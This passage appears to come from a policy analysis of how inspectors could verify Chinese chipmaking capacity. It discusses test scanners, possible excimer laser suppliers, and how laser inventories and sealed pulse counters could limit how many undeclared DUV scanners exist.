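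Testing a new scanner at one chipmaker is far from replacing hundreds of ASML scanners. A new scanner has to print accurately, run for long periods and expose wafers quickly, and one that prints accurately may still fall short on the other two. The American Enterprise Institute says no other company can match ASML's machines in both resolution and throughput. But slow scanners might be enough for a small secret production line. About a dozen, each running at a quarter of the speed of a busy ASML machine, could provide the immersion passes for Huawei's 2026 target.

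The institute does not identify the supplier of the test scanner's laser. It could be Beijing RSLaser, a company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences that develops excimer lasers for lithography, but this is a guess. The laser could also be imported, in which case Cymer or Gigaphoton might have a record of the sale even if the company never visited the fab.

A Chinese excimer laser would work on the same principle, but an inspectorate would have to start again on the details, because it would have no public chamber lifetimes, no history of billing and possibly no knowledge of how the controller stores its total. An agreement would need a domestic laser maker to provide:

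- a list of every laser and chamber it had built, with serial numbers and destinations;
- technical details of the counter, including what adds one to the total and what happens when a technician replaces the controller;
- data on chamber life and electrode wear, with used chambers for inspectors to examine;
- service records for each laser, including work by other companies;
- space inside the laser for a sealed device that counts pulses and signs the total.

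The list of lasers may be the most valuable of these. Every DUV scanner that prints with excimer light needs a laser, so a complete list would limit how many undeclared scanners could exist. Inspectors could check the list against the laser maker's purchases of electrodes, windows and other specialized parts, and could count finished lasers as they left the factory. They would have to start before the company had shipped many, because a few lasers already in storage could supply a secret production line.

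Foreign governments would have as little reason to trust a Chinese laser maker's pulse totals as China has to trust those from Cymer or Gigaphoton. A sealed counter would help in both cases. It would be easier to design into a new Chinese laser than to add to the hundreds of foreign lasers already in Chinese fabs.
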